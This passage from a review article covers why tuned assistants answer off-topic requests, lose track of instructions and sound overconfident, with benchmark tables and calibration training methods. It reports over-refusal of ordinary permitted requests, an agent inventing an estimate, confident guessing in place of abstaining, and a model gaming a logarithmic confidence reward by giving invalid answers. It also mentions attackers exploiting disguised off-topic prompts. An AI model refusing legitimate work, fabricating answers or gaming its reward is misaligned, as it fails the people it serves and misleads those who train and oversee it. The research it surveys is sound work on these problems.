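Tuned assistants may need so much prompting to refuse off-topic requests because raters reward helpful answers without knowing the job that a deployer will later assign. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that models from the same family had similar tendencies to refuse across generations and sizes, and attributes this more to post-training objectives than to architecture. However, the differences between families were not statistically significant, and the study examined safety refusals rather than refusals of off-topic requests. A direct test would train two copies of a model on ratings of the same replies, with only one set of raters seeing the system prompt.

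Another explanation is that training data contains too few requests that are harmless but out of scope. Safety examples teach a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, but give it little reason to refuse a request for a soup recipe. Sreedhar and colleagues greatly increased refusals by adding off-topic distractions to the training data. This shows that such examples can correct the behaviour, but not that their absence caused it.

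Training a model on examples of refusals doesn't always make it refuse more off-topic requests. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 questions for ten assistants. Half the questions were out of scope and paired with a fixed refusal. After training, Gemma 3 27B's refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from 94.2 to 53.6 per cent, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 59.6 to 2.9 per cent. The replies to the in-scope questions came from the same models running without a system prompt. Training on those replies may have taught the models to answer as if they had no assigned job, though the team didn't test this.

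A third possibility applies only to models that have had scope training. Yunis and colleagues compared the hidden states of Mistral 7B before and after such training. SFT and DPO mainly changed the states near the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the states SFT and DPO leave unchanged are "cracks" that attackers can exploit, which would fit with circuit breakers being more resistant to attack.

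The team measured the change in the states directly but only inferred its role in the failures. The model begins its reply at the end of the prompt, where the states can draw on everything before them, so a change there could be enough to produce a refusal. To test the explanation, researchers would have to alter the earlier states and see whether the attacks stopped working. The explanation also can't account for why an assistant with no scope training answers off-topic questions.

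### Do instructions fade during a conversation?

The system prompt comes at the start, so its influence may weaken as a conversation grows. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, the share of attention going to the system prompt dropped sharply at each new turn and then stayed fairly level until the next. Some decline is natural because a longer conversation divides attention among more tokens, and a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean the model follows the prompt less closely.

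Studies of behaviour show that models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7 per cent of the instructions that applied at the first turn and 65.3 per cent of those that applied at the eighth. *SEQUOR* (2026) gave models a single instruction at the start of a conversation and found that by turn 50 accuracy had fallen by an average of 26 per cent. Accuracy tended to recover when a new instruction replaced the old one, which suggests that recent instructions have more influence.

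Forgetting instructions as a conversation grows can't be the whole explanation. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that models broke their instructions in conversations of only six turns, even though the longest filled just 6.3 per cent of the text the model could process at once. This may have happened partly because the models adapted to the user's latest message. Forgetting is even harder to reconcile with OffTopicEval's main results, because the off-topic question came at the start of the conversation.

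Lei and colleagues also asked BankHelper ordinary banking questions before an off-topic one. Four of the five models refused less often as the number of banking questions grew, but Qwen3 30B was almost unaffected. In about 3 to 6 per cent of cases, the earlier questions changed whether Gemma and Mistral refused. Earlier on-topic questions therefore seem to worsen an existing weakness, and a deployer who tests only opening messages will underestimate the problem.

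### What reminders gain and lose

If the system prompt loses influence, a deployer can repeat it or direct the model back to it. Lei and colleagues tested two short additions after the user's message. One told the model to ignore the preceding text and focus on the system prompt. The other told it to reduce the user's message to the simplest equivalent question, which can reveal a disguised request. The table shows the results for English as percentages.

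| Model | Addition | In-scope answered | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| | Simplify question | 91.4 | 96.5 | 37.1 | 77.3 |
| | Focus on system prompt | 98.3 | 98.4 | 85.4 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| | Simplify question | 92.7 | 63.8 | 19.5 | 57.5 |
| | Focus on system prompt | 37.1 | 97.4 | 69.3 | 51.2 |
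| GPT-5 | None | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| | Simplify question | 98.4 | 98.9 | 74.5 | 92.2 |
| | Focus on system prompt | 98.2 | 99.3 | 73.4 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| | Simplify question | 81.9 | 100 | 70.6 | 83.6 |
| | Focus on system prompt | 56.6 | 100 | 93.8 | 71.4 |

The reminder about the system prompt fixed most of the problem for Llama 3.3 with almost no downside, but it made Gemma refuse nearly two thirds of the questions it was supposed to answer. With the reminder, Mistral answered slightly more in-scope questions in English, but its acceptance rate in Hindi fell from 66.6 to 18.6 per cent. A bank would need to test a reminder on its own model, in every language its customers use.

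The results don't show that restoring the system prompt's influence caused the gains. Both additions also made the model state whether it would answer before answering, and that step could have helped by itself. Testing the yes-or-no decision without the reminder would separate the two effects.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders over longer conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the whole role description reduced drift from the assigned behaviour by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 per cent. When another model identified what had changed and wrote a specific correction, drift fell by 87 per cent. This suggests that telling a model exactly what to correct can work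 better than repeating the whole description, although keeping a persona isn't the same as refusing off-topic questions.

Asking the model to write its own reminder can make it worse at following instructions. In *StateWise*, Llama 3.1 8B followed fewer instructions when it first had to list the ones that currently applied. Its lists were fully correct only 0.3 per cent of the time, so its reminders often contained the wrong rules.

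### The opposite error

An assistant can also refuse too readily, like the 2023 chat model that would not help kill a Linux process. The early Llama 2 chat models were the best-known examples of this error. Lambert says in *Over Optimization* that such refusals have become less prominent as developers have focused on a narrower set of harms.

Models still refuse some harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models on harmless prompts that look risky, and the models refused between 0.26 and 40.70 per cent of them. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12 per cent, including a request for help with a website about debatable topics and freedom of speech.

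Among these models, refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with giving harmful answers. The model that refused 40.70 per cent of harmless prompts still gave unsafe answers to 11.70 per cent of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5 7B refused only 0.80 per cent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16 per cent of harmful ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026), however, found a strong correlation of 0.836 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The results may differ partly because Al Hasan and Biswas counted a safe answer to a harmful prompt as a success even when the model hadn't refused. The two studies also used different models and prompts.

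For an assistant with one job, refusing in-scope requests is a more immediate problem than answering off-topic ones. In OffTopicEval, Mistral 24B refused 99.91 per cent of plain off-topic questions but answered only 73.14 per cent of in-scope ones. If a bank received 900 in-scope requests and 100 plain off-topic ones, Mistral would refuse about 242 of the in-scope requests and answer almost none of the off-topic ones. Llama 3.3 would refuse about 3 in-scope requests and answer 30 off-topic ones. Many banks would prefer Llama's mistakes, despite its much lower overall score, unless they expected frequent attacks. The in-scope test questions were multiple-choice, so the rates for real customers could be quite different.

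Which questions Mistral answered also depended on its instructions. With only the short job description, it answered 90.6 per cent of in-scope questions and refused 88.9 per cent of plain off-topic ones. With the full prompt, it refused 99.9 per cent of plain off-topic questions but answered only 71.7 per cent of in-scope ones. Most of that drop came when the team added the rules on manipulation, the stock refusal and the examples, after the list of forbidden tasks was already in place. The extra instructions had a much larger effect on disguised questions, raising refusals from 6.8 to 76.6 per cent.

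### Does a harmless answer matter?

A restaurant bot that writes a little code may do its owner little harm. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer whom Wright interviewed, compared this to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco. Another legal expert said that it did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. From this point of view, a company should worry more about refusing real customers than about answering an occasional off-topic question.

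Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". They see this as a warning that the assistant may also break more important rules. Their test of repeated lapses gives this some support, because answering one question made several models much less likely to refuse the next. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was a counterexample. It refused only 7.9 per cent of plain off-topic questions and 78.0 per cent of disguised ones, so its willingness to answer the plain ones was a poor guide to how it handled an attack. A company that wants to know whether its assistant will reveal confidential data should test that directly.

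Some out-of-scope answers are risky. In an example from Zhou (2026), *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, an assistant that explains how to use a clinical research platform could breach regulations or professional rules by answering a request for a diagnosis, even if the answer is medically correct. An assistant may also lack the information to answer an out-of-scope question. In an example from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent had to ask a colleague for permission to delete some software repositories. When the colleague asked something outside the task, the agent invented an estimate of "1-2 weeks".

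Deployers often add separate checks instead of relying on the assistant to refuse off-topic requests. Zhou places these checks in a guardrail layer that enforces the organisation's rules outside the model. Lambert mentions WildGuard and Llama Guard, which can screen both users' messages and a model's replies. Those filters look for unsafe content, so a bank that wants to block requests for poems and recipes also needs a relevance filter.

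A separate filter is easier to adjust than the assistant's training, and the bank can measure its errors on real messages. But the filter can block legitimate requests, and Yunis and colleagues warn that relevance classifiers are brittle and easy to get around. Limits on what the assistant can read and do, like those at T-Tech, reduce the harm when the filter misses an off-topic request.

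## Why do tuned assistants sound surer than they should, and what helps?

An assistant that keeps to its job can still give wrong answers. A bank customer who asks when a refund will arrive often can't check the answer, so how sure the assistant sounds partly determines whether the customer acts on it. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant gives 100 answers at 80 per cent confidence, about 80 are right.

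### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right. It gives another 100 at 60 per cent confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each group contains half the answers, so the error is the average of the two gaps, 0.125, which many papers write as 12.5 per cent.

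This model is right 62.5 per cent of the time, so it could reduce its error to zero by stating 62.5 per cent confidence in every answer, but its confidence would then not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, or AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 50 per cent for a model that always states the same confidence and 58 per cent for the model in the example.

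The Brier score combines the two concerns by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The example scores 0.25, the same as stating 50 per cent every time. A model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that it is right, so the score can serve as a training reward.

The result also depends on how confidence is measured. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes a model's internal token probabilities, the confidence it states in words or numbers (verbalised confidence), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another, and the bank's customer sees only the text, not the internal probabilities.

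### Before and after post-training

Pretraining encourages calibration in a base model because it penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. If a kind of statement is true 70 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 0.76 when the model gives it a probability of 90 per cent and 0.61 when the model gives it 70 per cent. Training therefore pulls the probability towards 70 per cent.

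In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this argument and reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the change, since post-training barely affected GPT-4's average exam score.

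One early response was to ask the model for its confidence instead of reading its internal probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude gave when asked was typically better calibrated than those probabilities on three sets of questions, often with about half the calibration error.

In more recent open models, the change from base model to assistant can be large. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and recorded the probability they assigned to each option. The paper tested the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and with the usual chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. The table shows calibration error as a percentage.

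| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Tuning raised the models' accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but tripled their calibration error. The chat format added a little more error. Calibration also differed widely between model families. After tuning, Gemma 3 4B had nearly four times the error of Llama 3.1 70B, although their base models were about equally well calibrated.

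Asking the models for their confidence did not remove the problem. When Qwen3 30B stated its confidence as a percentage, its error was 40.4 per cent as a base model and 67.6 per cent as a tuned model in the chat format. These errors are high partly because the test asked about all four options in turn, and three of them were wrong. A model that stated 90 per cent for every option would have an error of 65 per cent. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the more encouraging ones from 2023.

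The comparison also covers post-training as a whole. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages by testing three models from one line of development: the base model Mistral 7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the other two did better. This fits the argument about pretraining, because SFT keeps the logarithmic penalty and DPO replaces it. But this is only one model family, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues that found instruction tuning and synthetic training data to be major causes of miscalibration, so SFT can evidently do harm too.

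### Why the likelier answer becomes almost certain

The reweighting formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a reward that favours only right answers can still inflate internal probabilities. If a model can't tell a set of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70 per cent of them and answer B for the rest, a calibrated model gives A a probability of 70 per cent.

Suppose we now reward the model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A averages a reward of 0.7 and B averages 0.3, a gap of 0.4. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of A by exp(4), or about 55, which raises its probability to 99 per cent. Accuracy improves from 58 to nearly 70 per cent because the model now rarely answers B, but the model is 99 per cent confident in an answer that is right 70 per cent of the time.

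Choosing the likelier answer makes sense if the only aim is to be right, but the probability the model gives that answer then no longer measures how likely it is to be right. A reward learned from human raters has the same effect if they usually prefer correct answers. Entropy neurons don't seem to cause the change in confidence, since base and tuned models share most of them.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

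The calculation explains internal probabilities, but a model with inflated probabilities could still describe its answer as a guess. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked to the reward model for the cause of overconfident statements.

They first compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and one with DPO. Each model answered common-sense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT versions used a fairly wide range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly used the highest ones.

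The team then took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models and added a line stating a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same reply differed only in this line, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if the reply was the worse one in its original pair. When the better reply had a low score and the worse reply a high one, the models rated the worse reply higher much more often than before.

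This is direct evidence of a bias in the reward models, but it doesn't measure what human raters like. Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models had probably learned to favour assured writing in general and applied this to the unfamiliar line. Raters can also favour hedging, as they may have when InstructGPT learned to hedge about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

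Training that rewards sycophancy might also damage calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training Qwen3 8B with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The model gained 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting, and could gain up to 0.5 more for wording that expressed certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error rose from 9.7 to 10.3 per cent. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't show the "collapse" in the paper's title.

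The test may have been too weak to find an effect. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited what the short training run could change. The experiment also measured the probabilities of answer options, so it could have missed a change in how confidently the model wrote.

### More confidence in its own answers

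A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose turn it appears in. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each tuned model a question and a possible answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's turn.

The models were more confident in an answer when it seemed to be their own. On average, the difference was 16 percentage points when the team read the probability of the word "true", 18 when the models stated a percentage, and 27 when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied greatly between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

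Simple sycophancy would have the opposite effect, leading the model to rate the user's answer more highly. The bias may arise because example conversations mostly show assistants standing by what they have just written, but the experiment didn't test its cause.

A deployer can use the result without any training. After the assistant answers, the software puts the answer into a new user message and asks for a confidence rating. In the experiment, moving the answer lowered average calibration error by 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on how the team measured confidence. The method needs a second request to the model. The test also included many wrong options that the models might never have chosen, so the benefit for their real answers could differ.

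### Why guessing pays

Models sometimes guess when they could reply that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The differences between the dates were a sign of uncertainty, but none of the replies mentioned any.

Good calibration in a base model wouldn't have prevented this. A calibrated model that has no information about a birthday gives each date a small probability, but the software still picks one, so the reader sees a specific date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to invent at least 20 per cent of birthdays. In principle, post-training can fix this by teaching the model to say "I don't know".

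Their explanation for why it often doesn't is that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error costs k points, a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

from answering, and 0 from abstaining. With no penalty, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, so guessing is always better than abstaining. If errors cost 3 points, the same guess loses 2.2 points on average.

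| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 3 points for an error, answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 75 per cent confident. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold, t, in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its formula gives 3.) An unsure model could then guess when the instructions set no threshold and abstain when they set a high one.

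"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading guide could still score an admission of ignorance below an answer rated fair that contained invented details.

The arithmetic is certain, but its effect on real assistants is harder to establish. Benchmarks don't train models, though developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer training that encourages guessing. Verifiable rewards encourage guessing more directly, because "I don't know" fails the automatic check and gets the same reward as an error. T-Tech's support agent had a similar incentive when it was rewarded only for covering verified claims, and it hallucinated in most of its answers. A cleaner test would train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for errors and one without.

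OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes from the same analysis that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain. Accuracy can still never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no available answer.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Training can make a model more overconfident even without human raters. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, using only an automatic check of the answer as the reward. On problems from a 2024 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 88 to above 98 per cent. Its calibration error, counting only the groups in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 31.2 to 36.2 per cent.

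The team argues that, without a term that rewards varied output, the best policy puts all its probability on one correct solution. This claim is a little too strong, because a mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward. But training that only checks whether answers are correct never penalises a model for being too confident in a wrong answer.

Other experiments show less uniform results. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with a correctness reward, but measured the model's stated confidence. Calibration error fell from 34.4 to 31.5 per cent on mathematics benchmarks but rose from 46.9 to 51.5 per cent on general ones, which were unlike the training data.

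In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took Qwen3 4B Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on seven tasks. Calibration error fell from 16.3 per cent to 13.5 per cent with GRPO and to 11.7 per cent with DPO, although they write in the abstract that both methods degrade confidence.

Higher accuracy probably explains much of this improvement. If a model is nearly always close to 100 per cent confident, each extra right answer brings its accuracy closer to its confidence. In the GRPO run, accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and calibration error fell by 2.8. The model's ranking score barely changed, from 80.6 to 80.9 per cent, so it was hardly better at recognising its mistakes. DPO lowered the ranking score to 78.5.

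### Changing what the reward favours

Developers can correct reward models that favor confident wording. Leng and colleagues added confidence scores to replies, then fine-tuned a reward model to score the better reply in each pair higher when its stated confidence was high, and the worse reply higher when its stated confidence was low. They then used the corrected reward model in ordinary PPO. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B's calibration error was 6.4 percentage points lower than with the uncorrected reward model, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. The method also largely preserved performance on two chat benchmarks.

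Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a reply scores one point above average, stating 90 per cent confidence adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 10 per cent subtracts 0.8. For a reply one point below average, the signs reverse.

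Neither method needs known correct answers, which is convenient for open-ended chat. But both treat a reply people would prefer as likely to be right. A polished but false reply can score above average, and the model would then receive a higher reward for sounding sure of it.

When an answer key exists, the reward can score the stated confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced this approach as RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

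R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10 per cent confidence loses only 0.01.

If the true chance of being right is p, the model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence c equals p, and that reward is p². Since p² increases with p, the model is rewarded for finding better answers as well as for stating its confidence accurately.

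The exact form of the penalty matters. If the second term is instead the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a small test, a model trained with the logarithmic version learned to do this, giving an invalid answer almost every time, and ended up perfectly calibrated with no right answers. A model trained with the squared version reached 34.4 per cent accuracy with a calibration error of 2 per cent.

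Researchers disagree about whether RLCR reduces accuracy on real problems. Ma and colleagues found that it did, and argue that improving accuracy and lowering overconfidence change an overconfident model's weights in opposing directions. Their method, DCPO, separately rewards the part of the reply that solves the problem and the part that states the confidence. On five mathematics benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, averaged 4.3 per cent better than RLCR, and cut the original model's calibration error from 43.5 to 12.8 per cent.

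Wang and colleagues did not find the same drop in accuracy. In their tests, RLCR scored 65.3 per cent on mathematics, compared with 64.2 for a correctness reward alone and 64.7 for DCPO. Both teams used Qwen3 8B, but their benchmarks and training set-ups differed, so the drop may depend on those details.

### Teaching a model to state low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. Wang and colleagues found that three models, including Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B, gave a confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than 5 per cent of their answers, even when many of those answers were wrong. Their analysis shows that training pushes on a confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it. If the model states 30 per cent once in a thousand answers, training can do little to make that value more common, even when it would be suitable.

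RLCR improved the model's average confidence, but confidence still varied too little with difficulty. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and that answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60 per cent of the time, its right answers get a target of 80 per cent and its wrong ones 30 per cent, so the average target across all 50 answers is 60 per cent.

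The team then chose equal numbers of examples at each target confidence level, so that the model practised stating low confidence as often as high. When an example's answer was wrong, they trained the model only on the confidence statement, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate the bad solution.

The table shows averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, which resemble the training data, and eight general ones, which don't. All figures are percentages, and for ranking scores, higher is better.

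| Training of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | Ranking, maths | Accuracy, general | Calibration error, general | Ranking, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.3 | 34.4 | 71.9 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 65.7 |
| Correctness reward only | 64.2 | 31.5 | 73.2 | 43.9 | 51.5 | 64.2 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 14.5 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5 | 14.2 | 79.9 | 46.4 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
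| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 8.6 | 86.3 | 45.7 | 18.2 | 71.3 |

CalibSFT alone cut calibration error on mathematics from 34.4 to 14.2 per cent. It also lowered the error on general questions, but there it made the model worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The model seems to have learned to be less confident everywhere without learning which unfamiliar answers deserved less confidence. A bank that used such a model to decide which answers a person should check would probably catch fewer wrong answers.

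Adding RLCR reversed this loss and gave the best results in the table on every measure except accuracy on general questions. Even with RLCR, the error on general questions was about twice as high as on mathematics.

Supervised fine-tuning can also come after reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 4B Instruct on both its answers and its yes-or-no judgements of whether they were correct. Average calibration error fell from 16.3 to 3.4 per cent, the ranking score rose from 80.6 to 87.9, and accuracy rose from 78.2 to 82.0 per cent. But accuracy on trivia questions without supporting text fell from 54.2 to 52.5 per cent.

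The source of the example answers made a large difference to accuracy. Training on the original answers to a set of school mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 83.1 per cent, while training on correct solutions the model had written itself raised it to 94.6 per cent. Imitating its own correct solutions probably disturbed the model's reasoning less.

These gains are substantial, but the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test. CalibSFT's weaker ranking on general questions is a reason to doubt that the gains would fully carry over to new tasks.

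In the study, better confidence scores were useful for deciding when the model should look up supporting text. It did so only when its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. After SFT, the model achieved 95 per cent of the possible accuracy gain while looking up text for 58 per cent of questions. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 10 to 90 per cent increased the share of look-ups only from 25 to 31 per cent, because nearly all of the model's confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. The same approach could let a bank choose how many uncertain answers to pass to its staff.

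A developer who can't retrain an assistant can still correct its confidence scores. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this without labelled answers, using the better-calibrated confidence of a pretrained model as a guide. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent. The correction changes the recorded confidence number but not the assistant's wording, so an answer can still sound just as certain to users unless the developer shows them the number.

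### Current assistants

It is hard to tell how far these methods have reached the assistants people use now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, although all gave results on dozens of other tests.

Tests that count abstentions give a partial picture. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of questions correctly on a knowledge benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This was the highest score at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly 90 per cent. That rate is presumably a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, since it got more than half of all the questions right. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would then have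 answered 57 correctly and about 38 wrongly, and declined to answer only about 5. This supports the concern that high accuracy and a willingness to guess can go together, but OpenAI has since released newer models.
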